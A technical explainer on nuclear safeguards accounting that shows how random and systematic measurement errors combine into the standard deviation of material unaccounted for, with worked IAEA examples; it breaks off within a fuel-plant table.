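# Random and systematic measurement errors in the standard deviation of material unaccounted for

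## What material unaccounted for is, and why it is almost never zero

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of uranium or plutonium that a nuclear plant should hold according to its records and the amount that its staff measure when they take inventory. In a plant that handles the material in bulk, as powder, solution or scrap, staff cannot determine the amount by counting items. They weigh a container, take a sample, analyse it for uranium or plutonium concentration, and multiply the weight by that concentration. Each step adds a small error, so the records and the inventory disagree even when no material is missing. Sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement errors alone would produce, indicates how large a disagreement an inspector should expect from those errors.

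The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In the statistical part of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) calls material unaccounted for (MUF) its key index of how well a plant controls its material. American regulators call the same quantity inventory difference.

### The balance equation

The reasoning starts from conservation of mass. Over any stretch of time, the stock in a closed-off area can change only by what enters and what leaves. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos training manual, gives this as an exact equality between true amounts, then replaces every true amount with an estimate. The equality no longer holds exactly, and what is left over is MUF:

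MUF = I − O + B − E

I stands for inputs during the period, O for outputs (including waste), and B for the beginning inventory. The book inventory, I − O + B, is the amount that should be there. E is the ending inventory, or physical inventory, which is the amount staff find. A plant can calculate the balance for an element, such as plutonium, or for a single isotope, such as uranium-235.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. Its book inventory at the end of the year is 120 kg, but the staff measure 118 kg.

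MUF = 500 − 480 + 100 − 118 = 2 kg

MUF is positive for an apparent loss and negative for an apparent gain. The ending inventory of one period is the beginning inventory of the next, so the plant starts the next year with 118 kg on its books. A mistake in the year-end inventory therefore also affects the next year's MUF, by the same amount but with the opposite sign. If the staff overlooked a vessel containing the 2 kg and count it a year later, the second year's MUF is −2 kg, other things being equal.

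There may also have been no vessel and no loss. Here is one set of true amounts that would give the same books:

| Term | True amount (kg) | Recorded amount (kg) | Effect on MUF (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 499 | 500 | +1 |
| Outputs | 480.5 | 480 | +0.5 |
| Beginning inventory | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ending inventory | 118.5 | 118 | +0.5 |
| MUF | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Each error in the table is less than half a per cent of the amount measured. But MUF is a small difference between large sums, and 0.2 per cent of a 500 kg throughput is a kilogram. The errors would cancel exactly only by coincidence, so Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a material balance program, treats a non-zero MUF as normal for a plant that has lost no material.

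### Areas, periods, items and strata

Each MUF is calculated for one material balance area over one period of time. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), an area qualifies if the operator can determine the quantity in each transfer across its boundary and, when necessary, the physical inventory inside it. Most plants are a single area, but large ones, such as reprocessing plants (which recover plutonium and uranium from spent fuel), often have two or more. Operators report transfers across an area's boundary to the IAEA, but not movements within it.

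The material balance period is the time from one physical inventory to the next. By the IAEA handbook's convention, it starts at midnight after the first inventory day and ends at midnight on the second inventory day.

When material moves between areas, the shipper and receiver each measure it. The receiving plant first records the shipper's figure. If the shipper declared 10.00 kg and the receiver measures 9.97 kg, the receiver then reports a shipper/receiver difference of 0.03 kg and lowers its book inventory by that amount. Because the plant makes this adjustment before calculating the material balance, the discrepancy does not contribute to MUF.

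Within an area, accountants sort the material into three levels. The IAEA manual uses these definitions:

- An item is a single unit with its own weight, volume or direct measurement, usually one container.
- A batch is a set of items to which one value for the concentration of uranium or plutonium applies.
- A stratum is a group of batches of like material, which the plant measures in the same way.

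In the manual's example of a plant that makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, one input stratum is plutonium oxide powder, with 1,536 kg of plutonium in 768 containers, grouped into 24 batches of 32. The staff weigh every container, but they take only four samples per batch and apply the resulting concentration to all 32 containers. The plant's solid waste is another stratum, with only 0.4 kg of plutonium in 100 containers. The staff measure each of these containers separately, so each is a batch of one. The grouping into batches matters because an error in one concentration value affects every container in the batch. The manual warns that "batch" can cover a slightly different grouping in reports to the IAEA.

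Some areas, such as a store of sealed cans, hold only items. Accounting there consists of counting the cans, checking their identities and confirming that nobody has tampered with them, and MUF should be zero. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, which reproduces the entry in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, treats a non-zero MUF in such an area as a problem to investigate, perhaps an accounting mistake. The entry treats a non-zero MUF as expected in bulk areas.

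### Error, variance and standard deviation

In *Essential Statistical Concepts*, Croft and Burr (2021) use "error" to mean the measured value minus the true value, so an error can be positive or negative. Nobody knows the size of the error in a real measurement, since anyone who knew it would correct for it. But a plant's operators can learn from experience with their instruments how widely the errors spread.

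Variance measures the spread of measurement errors. Suppose a can contains exactly 10 kg and four weighings give 9.98, 10.02, 9.98 and 10.02 kg. Each reading is off by 0.02 kg, so the variance, which is the average of the squared errors, is 0.0004 kg². Its square root is the standard deviation, 0.02 kg, which is easier to interpret because it is in kilograms. Dividing that by 10 kg gives the relative standard deviation, 0.002 or 0.2 per cent. Relative figures are convenient where errors grow with the amount measured, as they do in many assays. A scale is more likely to have a fixed error in grams.

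Sigma-MUF is the same kind of standard deviation, but for the whole balance instead of one can. If the plant could measure the same year's material many times, with new measurement errors each time, the resulting MUF values would scatter, and sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of that scatter. No plant can do this, so statisticians calculate sigma-MUF from the errors of the individual measurements. The calculation depends heavily on whether an error changes with every measurement or stays the same over many of them.

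### True and observed MUF

The figure in a plant's report is the observed MUF. The IAEA manual distinguishes it from the true MUF, which is what the balance would show if every measurement were perfect:

observed MUF = true MUF + net effect of the measurement errors

If the errors average to zero over many imagined repetitions, the observed MUF averages to the true MUF. In any single year, it can be above or below the true value.

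Even the true MUF need not be zero in a plant from which no one has diverted material. Plutonium settles in pipes, ducts and glove boxes where staff cannot measure it (called holdup). Some also leaves in waste streams that the plant measures badly or not at all. Pillay's manual describes how irregular cleaning makes the problem worse, because holdup builds up unseen and the balance then shifts when staff clean out the equipment. In the equation, the build-up produces positive MUFs and the clean-out a negative one, although the amount of plutonium on the site has not changed. Sandia's account oversimplifies by attributing the non-zero balance of a normally running plant to measurement error.

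Recording mistakes also count towards the true MUF. If a can in the ending inventory is measured at 10.93 kg but a clerk enters 10.39 kg, MUF rises by 0.54 kg. The word "true" is a little misleading here, since nothing is missing. Croft and Burr list transcription slips among the causes of total measurement error, whereas the IAEA manual defines an error as the difference between the measured and true values, and a mistake as the difference between the reported and measured values. The IAEA's usage is more helpful for sigma-MUF, because only errors enter the calculation.

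Theft and diversion (the removal of material for weapons or for unknown purposes) are the remaining contributors to MUF and the reason anyone computes it. They look the same in the material balance as holdup or a typing error. The IAEA handbook therefore treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not as a sign in itself that diversion has occurred.

### What sigma-MUF leaves out

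Sigma-MUF reflects only the measurement process and assumes that the process is working properly. Adding 3 kg of unmeasured holdup to the example plant would raise MUF by 3 kg without changing the calculated sigma-MUF. The clerk's swapped digits have the same effect on a smaller scale. A MUF far larger than sigma-MUF is therefore evidence of something besides ordinary measurement error, but the figures alone do not identify the cause. Under the IAEA manual, inspectors start with the statistical comparison and then look for the cause by means that may be largely non-statistical.

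Pillay's manual includes more in the uncertainty. It recommends regular clean-outs, measurements of what remains in the equipment, and a model of the holdup whose uncertainty goes into the total for the balance. The two approaches are compatible once the plant enters its holdup estimate in the books, because the estimate is then a term in the balance with its own error. If a plant leaves holdup out altogether, its MUFs will fall outside the expected range more often than sigma-MUF implies.

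The sigma-MUF that a plant calculates also differs from the true value, which nobody knows. The IAEA manual attributes the difference to estimated error sizes, approximate formulas and mistakes in applying those formulas. One common mistake is to treat a standard concentration factor as though it had no error. Another is to forget that an item received during the period and still in stock at the end appears in both I and E, so its error cancels. Inspectors can use experience with similar plants to judge roughly whether the operator's figure is reasonable.

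### Balances that cannot fail

This assumes that the plant has measured all four terms. Suppose the example plant measures 470 kg of plutonium in its product but never measures its waste drums. An accountant completes the books by calculating the waste as 500 + 100 − 470 − 118 = 12 kg. Outputs now total 482 kg, which makes MUF exactly zero.

If a thief takes 5 kg before the inventory, the staff find 113 kg instead of 118, the same subtraction puts 17 kg in the waste drums, and MUF is still zero. Measurement errors don't show up either, because an input figure that is 1 kg too high makes the waste figure 1 kg too high as well. The IAEA manual calls a MUF calculated by difference in this way meaningless. The same problem arises when any of the four terms is found by subtraction. Pillay's manual mentions subtraction as a practical way to estimate the material inside running equipment. That may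 be good enough for a process engineer, but a balance that uses the result cannot reveal a loss. A bulk plant that reports zero year after year has probably left at least one term unmeasured.

### Who computes MUF, and under what rules

The plant operator measures the material, keeps the records, takes the physical inventory and closes the balance. The operator's accounts then go to a state authority, which runs the national accounting system and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA checks the reports against the plant's records and makes its own measurements, which are necessary because an operator who removed 2 kg and overstated the ending inventory by 2 kg would leave the MUF unchanged.

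The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires member states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 sets the aim as timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which one explosive device could be made, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Paragraph 29 describes material accountancy as the measure "of fundamental importance", complemented by measures such as seals and cameras.

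Under paragraph 30, the IAEA's checks must end in a technical conclusion that gives the MUF of every material balance area for a given period and its accuracy. The statement of accuracy has to come from sigma-MUF or something like it. Under paragraph 55, the operator's measurement system must conform to the latest international standards or match them in quality. Other paragraphs require the operator to keep estimates of random and systematic error on file, and the state to have procedures for evaluating unmeasured inventory and unmeasured losses. The state must send in its material balance report, with MUF as the last entry, within 30 days of the physical inventory.

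## Random, short-term systematic and long-term systematic errors

Operators estimate random and systematic errors separately because errors build up differently over a year of measurements depending on how many measurements share them. A random error takes a new value in each measurement. A short-term systematic error keeps the same value until a condition changes, such as the calibration of an instrument, and then takes a new one. A long-term systematic error has the same value in all measurements made with one method throughout the balance period.

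One source can produce more than one kind of error. Plants often measure the level of liquid in a tank with a manometer, which balances the pressure of that liquid against a column of another liquid. Converting the column's height into a tank level requires the density of the manometer liquid. Brouns, Roberts and Merrill (1980), in *Monitoring the Random Errors of Nuclear Material Measurements*, class a mistake in that density as a bias, because operators use the same figure for every reading. But changes in room temperature also alter the liquid's actual density slightly between readings, which adds a random error.

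### Six pellets in two laboratories

The IAEA manual introduces the three kinds of error with an example in which chemists analyse each of six nominally identical uranium dioxide fuel pellets for its percentage of uranium. A result can differ from the nominal percentage because of a small deviation in the pellet's composition or a small error in the analysis. Both vary from pellet to pellet, so both count as random errors. One analysis per pellet cannot separate them, but a second would, because the composition would stay the same while the analytical error changed.

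The analytical method may also have its own error. If it gives results that are 0.05 percentage points too high, it does so for all six pellets, so this is a long-term systematic error.

Now suppose that three pellets go to one laboratory, which analyses them in a single session, and three go to another, which analyses them in three separate sessions. Each laboratory has its own error, and so does each session. The full model is:

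measured percentage = nominal percentage + method error + laboratory error + session error + pellet's own errors

Here are some invented errors for the six results, in percentage points of uranium:

| Pellet | Laboratory, session | Method error | Laboratory error | Session error | Pellet's own errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, A | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
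| 2 | 1, A | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 1, A | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2, B | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 2, C | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 2, D | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The average of the six results is 0.043 points too high. The pellets' own errors are as large as 0.04, but they nearly cancel and add only 0.002 to the average. The method error adds its full 0.05. The laboratory errors are short-term systematic errors, because each one affects some of the six results but not all of them.

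These labels hold only for this set of data, and a different selection of pellets could change them even if the laboratories stayed the same. If the chemists had analysed only pellets 1 to 3, every result would contain the first laboratory's error and the error of session A, so both would be long-term systematic errors. If they had analysed only pellets 4 to 6, the second laboratory's error would be long-term systematic, but the session errors would differ for every pellet and behave as random errors.

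The example also shows the risk of correcting a laboratory's results after a single comparison. The first laboratory did all its work in session A, so its results show only the sum of the laboratory and session errors, +0.01. Subtracting 0.01 from all its future results would partly correct for a session that is over. According to the IAEA, the variation between sessions may well be larger than the variation between laboratories. Its manual therefore recommends, in most cases, that analysts combine the two into one variance and not try to correct for each laboratory.

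An accountant at a plant has to make the same kind of judgement about how often a scale's error changes. Recalibrating the scale gives it a new short-term systematic error, but the error can also shift between recalibrations, so the calibration log alone may not show every change.

### Errors that add and errors that multiply

The pellet model is additive, meaning that each error is a fixed amount on top of the true value. In the notation of Pillay's manual, where m is the measured value, t the true value, b the systematic error and e the random error:

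m = t + b + e

This suits a scale that reads 3 g too high for any load, whether a 100 g sample or a 10 kg can.

In a multiplicative model, the errors are fractions of the true value:

m = t(1 + b + e)

The manometer needs this model. If the density figure is 1 per cent too high, a level of 200 cm reads 2 cm too high and a level of 50 cm reads 0.5 cm too high. Pillay's manual has a similar example with radiation counters, where staff divide an item's count rate by a calibration constant to get the mass of nuclear material. If the constant is 2 per cent too large, every mass comes out about 2 per cent too small, which is about 20 g for a 1 kg item and 100 g for a 5 kg item.

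The error in the final figure may not be additive even when the errors in the individual steps are. When a plant multiplies weight by concentration, an error of 0.001 in the concentration (say, 0.881 instead of 0.880) changes the result by 1 g of uranium for 1 kg of powder and by 10 g for 10 kg.

The choice of model matters little unless the items vary in size. For example, if two cans contain 1 kg and 9 kg of plutonium, and each measurement has a random error of 1 per cent, the standard deviations are 0.01 kg and 0.09 kg. Squaring them, adding and taking the square root gives 0.091 kg for the total. An additive model that assigned both cans the error of an average 5 kg can would give 0.071 kg.

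Burr (2016) found a gap of this sort when calculating the difference between an operator's and an inspector's figures for a whole stratum. The true amounts in his example had a relative standard deviation of 50 per cent across items. With errors of comparable size, the additive model gave a standard deviation of 270.8 and the multiplicative model 310.2, about 15 per cent more.

Statisticians often turn a multiplicative model into an additive one by taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The method relies on ln(1 + x) being close to x when x is small. This holds for an error of 1 per cent, where ln(1.01) is 0.00995, but not for an error of 50 per cent, where ln(1.5) is 0.405. Burr accepts the approximation if the combined error stays within about 20 per cent of the true value, which corresponds to a relative standard deviation of about 8 per cent or less. Good chemical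 analyses are well inside that limit, but some measurements that inspectors encounter are outside it.

### Nineteen cylinders of uranium hexafluoride

Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which they receive and ship in cylinders. In an example from the IAEA manual, staff weigh 19 cylinders over four days, with 4 on the first day, 3 on the second, 7 on the third and 5 on the fourth. The model is additive and has one error of each kind:

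- The scale has an error that affects all 19 cylinders, with a standard deviation of 0.6 lb.
- Each day has an error that affects every cylinder weighed on that day, with a standard deviation of 1.2 lb.
- Each weighing has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 1.6 lb.

If the scale reads 0.6 lb too high, the total weight of the 19 cylinders will be 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 lb too high. The scale therefore contributes 19² × 0.6² to the variance of the total. The same reasoning applies to the error shared by each day's group of cylinders. The random errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variances add up to 19 × 1.6².

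| Error | Variance of one error (lb²) | Multiplier | Contribution to the total (lb²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.36 | 19² = 361 | 129.96 |
| Day | 1.44 | 4² + 3² + 7² + 5² = 99 | 142.56 |
| Single weighing | 2.56 | 19 | 48.64 |
| Total | | | 321.16 |

The standard deviation of the total weight is the square root of 321.16, or 17.9 lb. The scale's error is the smallest of the three for any one cylinder, but it accounts for 40 per cent of the variance of the total. The random error is the largest for one cylinder but accounts for only 15 per cent.

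Treating every error as independent would multiply all three variances by 19, giving a variance of 19 × (0.36 + 1.44 + 2.56) = 82.84 lb² and a standard deviation of 9.1 lb, about half the correct figure.

The weight of a single cylinder has a standard deviation of 2.1 lb (the square root of 0.36 + 1.44 + 2.56), regardless of which errors are random and which are systematic. The distinction matters for a total over many items, because its uncertainty cannot be calculated from the uncertainty of one item alone. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Application of the Enrichment Meter Principle for Nondestructive Assay* (Burr, Croft and Jarman, 2015), specialists who measure nuclear material by its radiation keep random and systematic errors separate so that they can state the uncertainty of both a single item and a total.

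The weighing schedule also affects the standard deviation of the total, even when the quality of the scale stays the same. If the staff weighed all 19 cylinders on one day, that day's error would apply to every cylinder, and the standard deviation would rise to 26.4 lb. If they weighed one cylinder a day for 19 days, the daily error would act as a random error, and the standard deviation would fall to 14.4 lb.

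### Why repeating a measurement shrinks only the random error

If the staff weigh each cylinder four times on its assigned day and average the readings, they divide the random variance by four, from 2.56 to 0.64 lb². Averaging does not reduce the scale's error or the day's error, because each is the same in all four readings. The standard deviation of the total therefore falls only from 17.9 to 16.9 lb, and it would still be 16.5 lb if the staff repeated each weighing a thousand times. Weighing the cylinders again on other days would also reduce the day's contribution, but the standard deviation could not fall below 11.4 lb, the contribution of the scale's error alone.

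Measuring more items reduces the random error as a percentage of the total weight. With 1,900 cylinders instead of 19, the random part of the uncertainty in the total grows from 7 lb to 70 lb, but the total weight grows about a hundredfold, so the random part falls to about a tenth of its earlier percentage. The scale's part grows from 11.4 lb to 1,140 lb and remains the same percentage.

A bulk plant makes many measurements in a year, so its random errors tend to become unimportant and its systematic errors limit how small sigma-MUF can be. The IAEA suggests that some plants may be spending too much effort updating their estimates of random errors, which hardly affect sigma-MUF. Inspectors measure far fewer items, so random errors matter more to them.

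Jaech (1976), in *Can the Effects of Systematic Errors on LE-MUF Be Reduced?*, accepts that there is such a floor. LE-MUF is the limit of error of MUF, usually twice its standard deviation. He suggests supplementing MUF in some cases with a "conditional MUF", which compares the current period with earlier ones. If the same measurement error raises MUF by 1 kg every year, comparing one year with another removes it. But the comparison would also hide a theft of 1 kg every year.

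### Known biases and what remains after correction

Staff can look for a systematic error by measuring a standard, an object with an assigned value for its weight or composition. The estimated bias is the average reading minus the assigned value, and staff can subtract it from later results. The estimate will not be exact, because the readings have random errors and the assigned value may be slightly wrong. The difference between the real bias and the estimate stays in every corrected result.

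Some statisticians use "bias" for the part they can estimate and correct, and "systematic error" for what is left. Others, including Brouns and colleagues, treat the two words as synonyms. Keeping them apart is more useful for sigma-MUF, since a bias that the staff have already removed adds nothing to the uncertainty, but the residual does. Its variance is:

variance of the assigned value + (variance of the readings ÷ number of readings)

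Taking more readings reduces the second term but not the first. The IAEA therefore considers recalibration a step in the right direction, but calls it faulty reasoning to expect frequent recalibration to eliminate systematic errors. If a plant recalibrates every week against the same standard, the error in that standard's assigned value still affects its measurements all year.

To decide whether a correction is worthwhile, the IAEA manual compares the estimated bias with the standard deviation that would remain after correcting for it. In one of its examples, staff weigh a standard 42 times on a scale for nuclear fuel, and the readings average 0.226 g too low. If the standard's weight is exact, correcting for the bias leaves a standard deviation of 0.07 g, so the correction is statistically worthwhile. The manual still advises against changing old records, since the bias is small and some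 of the fuel rods may already have left the plant. It is better to adjust the scale or correct future readings.

A second example has the opposite result. A plutonium standard has an assigned value of 22.12 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Twelve analyses of it average 22.093, so the estimated bias is −0.027. Correcting for it would leave a standard deviation of 0.042, mostly from the standard itself. Because 0.042 is larger than 0.027, the manual does not correct the results and uses 0.027 as the size of the systematic error.

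Leaving the results unchanged is sensible, but the 0.027 looks too low. If the assigned value could easily be wrong by 0.04, the real bias could easily be larger than 0.027. According to the manual, neither estimate is of high statistical quality.

The readings also need to cover more than one session. In a third example, staff measure a uranium standard with a mass spectrometer 17 times, in four sessions of 4, 6, 3 and 4 readings. The average is 0.014 percentage points of uranium-235 too high. If the staff treat the readings as 17 independent results, the residual after correction appears to have a standard deviation of 0.006. But the readings within a session share a short-term error, just as the cylinders weighed on one day do, so the four sessions provide only four draws of that error, however many readings each includes. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation to 0.011.

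### Can a fixed error have a variance?

An old objection to all of these calculations is that a systematic error is constant, so it makes no sense to give it a nonzero variance. Brouns and colleagues define a systematic error as constant and always in the same direction. On that definition, the cylinder scale is off by one particular amount, perhaps +0.5 lb, and the variance of that error can't be 0.36 lb².

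Pillay's manual explains that people use "systematic error" in two kinds of model. In a fixed effects model, the error is an unknown constant. In a random effects model, the plant has picked its scale at random from a group of scales, each with its own bias, and the variance describes the spread of biases in the group. The manual recommends calling the constant a "bias" and the randomly selected bias a "random effect". It cites a 1970s dispute among safeguards statisticians that began with Jaech's *Some Thoughts on Random Errors, Systematic Errors, and Biases*.

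The IAEA uses the random effects model, in which a systematic error is a random draw from a population, just as a random error is. The only difference is that one draw applies to all the measurements. The scale has a single unknown bias, and the variance of 0.36 lb² describes the spread of values it could have had.

Treating the scale's bias as a draw from a distribution is practical because it gives a single standard deviation for the 19 cylinders, 17.9 lb. Without a variance for the bias, an accountant would have to report 13.8 lb, from the day and random errors alone, and add that the total is also off by some unknown amount, which an inspector could not do much with.

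The approach is most convincing when the population really exists. For example, a manufacturer may have sold hundreds of scales of the same type, and a buyer can find out how much they differ. The residual after a correction also qualifies, because repeating the calibration would give different readings and so a different residual. The approach is harder to defend for a flaw in a method that every laboratory uses, because there is no population of alternative flaws to draw from. The variance is then a judgement about how wrong the method might be.

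The disagreement extends beyond nuclear accounting. *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (Colclough, 1987) contrasts an "orthodox" theory, based on the distinction between random and systematic errors, with a rival that accompanied newer ways of combining uncertainties. Shipman (2019), writing from a fuel manufacturer in *Simplifying Statistical Error Modeling of Nuclear Material Measurements*, considers all statistical error models somewhat debatable because of the assumptions they need.

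The objection does identify a real risk of misreading a series of results. Suppose the scale's bias is +0.6 lb and the plant uses the scale to weigh many shipments of 19 cylinders each, on the same four-day pattern. The errors in the totals will scatter around +11.4 lb with a standard deviation of 13.8 lb, rather than around zero with a standard deviation of 17.9 lb. An inspector who sees ten shipments in a row that all seem slightly heavy should not count them as ten independent pieces of evidence, because the same scale bias affects all ten.

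## Combining the errors of receipts, shipments and inventories

The total weight of 19 cylinders involved only addition, so an error that all the weights shared grew with each cylinder. MUF also involves subtraction. If a plant weighs both receipts and shipments on a scale that reads too high, it overstates both, and part of the error cancels when the shipments are subtracted. To calculate sigma-MUF, an accountant therefore has to know which measurements share an error and whether each one is added or subtracted.

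### The variance of a sum

The true amounts in MUF = I − O + B − E are fixed, so only the measurement errors make MUF scatter. If each term has an error e, then:

error in MUF = e(I) − e(O) + e(B) − e(E)

The variance of MUF is the average square of this error. With inputs and outputs alone, the square is:

(e(I) − e(O))² = e(I)² + e(O)² − 2 × e(I) × e(O)

The averages of the first two terms are the variances of I and O. Statisticians call the average of the product e(I) × e(O) the covariance. If the two errors are unrelated, the product is positive about as often as it is negative, and the covariance is zero. If the same faulty scale causes both errors, they tend to have the same sign, and the covariance is positive. The result is:

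Var(I − O) = Var(I) + Var(O) − 2 Cov(I, O)

All four terms of the balance give four variances and six covariances:

Var(MUF) = Var(I) + Var(O) + Var(B) + Var(E) + 2 Cov(I, B) + 2 Cov(O, E) − 2 Cov(I, O) − 2 Cov(I, E) − 2 Cov(B, O) − 2 Cov(B, E)

A covariance has a plus sign when its two terms are on the same side of the balance and a minus sign when they are on opposite sides. Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and colleagues (2005), in *Sensitivity of MBA structure and KMP instrumentation on MUF*, start from the same expression when describing a training program for plant operators. They drop the covariances for simplicity, which leaves the sum of the four variances.

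Dropping the covariance terms is safe only if the errors are unrelated. Croft and Burr call it bad practice to assume this without analysis, and two of their exercises show that the mistake can make the calculated uncertainty too small or too large. In one, the second of two readings is always exactly twice the first, and the quantity of interest is twice the first reading plus three times the second. Leaving out the covariance makes the standard deviation about 21 per cent too small. In the other, the quantity is x² divided by x, which is just x. Treating the numerator and denominator as independent makes the variance five times too large.

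### Square then sum, or sum then square

Few accountants work out the six covariances directly. It is easier to follow each error through the balance.

Take three cans of 10 kg each, two received and one shipped, and a method with a relative standard deviation of 1 per cent. If the error is random, each can has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The covariances are zero, and the signs don't matter because squaring removes them:

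random variance = 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03 kg²

If the error is systematic, one relative error s applies to all three cans. The error in the balance is then 10s + 10s − 10s = 10s, and its variance is:

systematic variance = (10 + 10 − 10)² × 0.01² = 0.01 kg²

If the plant had received all three cans, the random variance would still be 0.03 kg², but the systematic variance would be 30² × 0.01² = 0.09 kg². Where the material is in the balance therefore determines whether a systematic error matters more than a random one of the same size.

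The general rule, which the IAEA manual gives as the difference between its two sets of formulas, is:

- For random errors, square each contribution and then add the squares.
- For systematic errors, add the amounts that one method measured, with their signs, and then square the total.

In the second step, a separate signed total is calculated for each method. If two scales have unrelated errors, the squares of their contributions to the standard deviation are added, as for any independent errors. The covariance formula gives the same answer, because a shared relative error with standard deviation s gives two items of x and y kg a covariance of xys².

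For N equal batches on the same side of the balance, the total has N times the random variance of one batch and N² times the systematic variance, as it did for the 19 cylinders. An error that lasts for only one calibration needs a separate signed total for each calibration.

### The formula for one stratum

A bulk plant may weigh thousands of containers, and nobody wants to write out a term for each. The IAEA manual therefore works by stratum. If a stratum contains x kg in N items of equal size, and each measurement has a relative random error with standard deviation w, the variance of the total is:

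N × (x/N)² × w² = x² × w²/N

When staff weigh items, take samples and analyse them, each step has its own random error and its own number of repetitions. Writing w, p and a for the relative standard deviations of one weighing, one sample and one analysis, the manual's formula becomes:

random variance = x² × (w²/number of weighings + p²/number of samples + a²/number of analyses)

The counts cover the whole stratum. In the manual's example of a uranium fuel plant, the first stratum is uranium dioxide powder containing 240,000 kg of uranium. It arrives in 80 batches of 150 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Staff weigh every container, take five samples per batch and analyse each sample once.

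| Step | Relative standard deviation | Number | Contribution (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | 0.0658% | 12,000 | 2.1 |
| Sampling | 0.0531% | 400 | 40.6 |
| Analysis | 0.0433% | 400 | 27.0 |
| Total | | | 69.7 |

Weighing is the least precise of the three steps but adds the least to the variance, since the staff do it 30 times as often. The random error of the whole stratum has a standard deviation of 8.3 kg, or 0.0035 per cent of the uranium.

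The formula assumes that every batch in the stratum has the same number of items, samples and analyses. Real batches vary, but according to the manual, moderate departures from the assumptions have a negligible effect in many cases.

Systematic errors need no such counts. For each scale, sampling procedure and analytical method, the accountant calculates a signed total:

signed total = inputs + beginning inventory − outputs − ending inventory

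The signed total for a measurement method includes only material measured by that method. The contribution of the method's systematic error to the variance of MUF is the square of this total multiplied by the square of the method's relative systematic standard deviation.

If the standard deviation of an error is a fixed number of grams per measurement, the signed total is a number of measurements instead of a number of kilograms. The random part of the variance is then the number of measurements times the random error variance of a single measurement.

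### A reprocessing plant

The simpler of two worked examples in the IAEA manual is a reprocessing plant. Over one balance period, the plant receives 40 batches of dissolved fuel, each containing about 10 kg of plutonium, and measures them in a tank. It ships 18 batches of plutonium nitrate solution, each containing about 22 kg of plutonium, and discards 16 batches of waste, each containing about 0.25 kg. Inputs and outputs each total about 400 kg. At each physical inventory, the staff also measure ten process vessels, which hold very little plutonium because the plant has just cleaned them out.

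The manual gives one random and one systematic standard deviation for each stream, in kilograms per batch. Each standard deviation combines the errors from volume measurement, sampling and analysis. Because the errors are in kilograms per batch, the multipliers are numbers of batches.

| Stream and error | Standard deviation for one batch (kg) | Multiplier | Contribution (kg²) | Share of variance |
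|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, systematic | 0.044 | 40² = 1,600 | 3.0976 | 46.4% |
| Input, random | 0.109 | 40 | 0.4752 | 7.1% |
| Product, systematic | 0.082 | 18² = 324 | 2.1786 | 32.6% |
| Product, random | 0.191 | 18 | 0.6567 | 9.8% |
| Waste, systematic | 0.030 | 16² = 256 | 0.2304 | 3.4% |
| Waste, random | 0.052 | 16 | 0.0433 | 0.6% |
| Vessels, random | 0.002 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |
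| Total | | | 6.6818 | |

Sigma-MUF is the square root of 6.6818, which is 2.585 kg, or about 0.65 per cent of the plutonium that entered the plant.

Systematic errors account for 82 per cent of the variance, even though the random error is larger in each batch. As with the cylinders, the systematic error is larger in the total. Over 40 input batches, the random standard deviation is 0.69 kg and the systematic one is 1.76 kg.

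The vessel measurements also have a systematic error, but the manual gives no value for it. The same error affects ten vessels in the beginning inventory and ten in the ending inventory, so it cancels whatever its size.

Treating every error as independent would give a sigma-MUF of 1.18 kg, less than half the correct figure. The opposite mistake is to apply the random error to the period's total as though the plant had measured it all at once. The input's random standard deviation is 1.09 per cent of a batch, and applying that percentage to the total of 400 kg would give 4.36 kg, more than six times the correct 0.69 kg.

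The formula in Sandia National Laboratories' documentation could easily lead a user to make the second mistake. It multiplies the square of each location's total by the sum of the random and systematic variances, which is right for a total measured once. The documentation includes a note to adjust for n repeated measurements by reducing the relative standard deviations by about 1/n, but only the random variance should be divided by n.

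The manual also assumes that the input and product measurements share no systematic error, which may not be quite true in a real plant. If a laboratory calibrated both analyses against the same plutonium standard, an error in the standard's assigned value would affect both sides of the balance and mostly cancel, so 2.585 kg would be somewhat too high.

### A uranium fuel plant

The plant that receives the 240,000 kg of uranium in powder makes it into sintered pellets. It has seven strata. Its beginning and ending inventories contain the same amounts of two kinds of scrap, dirty scrap and sludge from the machines that grind the pellets to size.

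| Stratum | Sign in MUF | Uranium (kg) | Weighings | Samples | Random variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder received | + | 240,000 | 12,000 | 400 | 69.68 |
| Pellets shipped | − | 238,800 | 47,760 | 240 | 77.58 |
| Solid waste | − | 1,200 | none | none | 1.73 |
| Dirty scrap, beginning | + | 7,200 | 1,800 | 60 | 931.89 |
| Grinder sludge, beginning | + | 4,000 | 800 | 48 | 832.79 |
| Dirty scrap, ending | − | 7,200 | 1,800 | 60 | 931.89 |
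| Grinder sludge, ending | − | 4,000 | 800 | 48 | 832.79 |
| Total | | | | | 3,678.35 |

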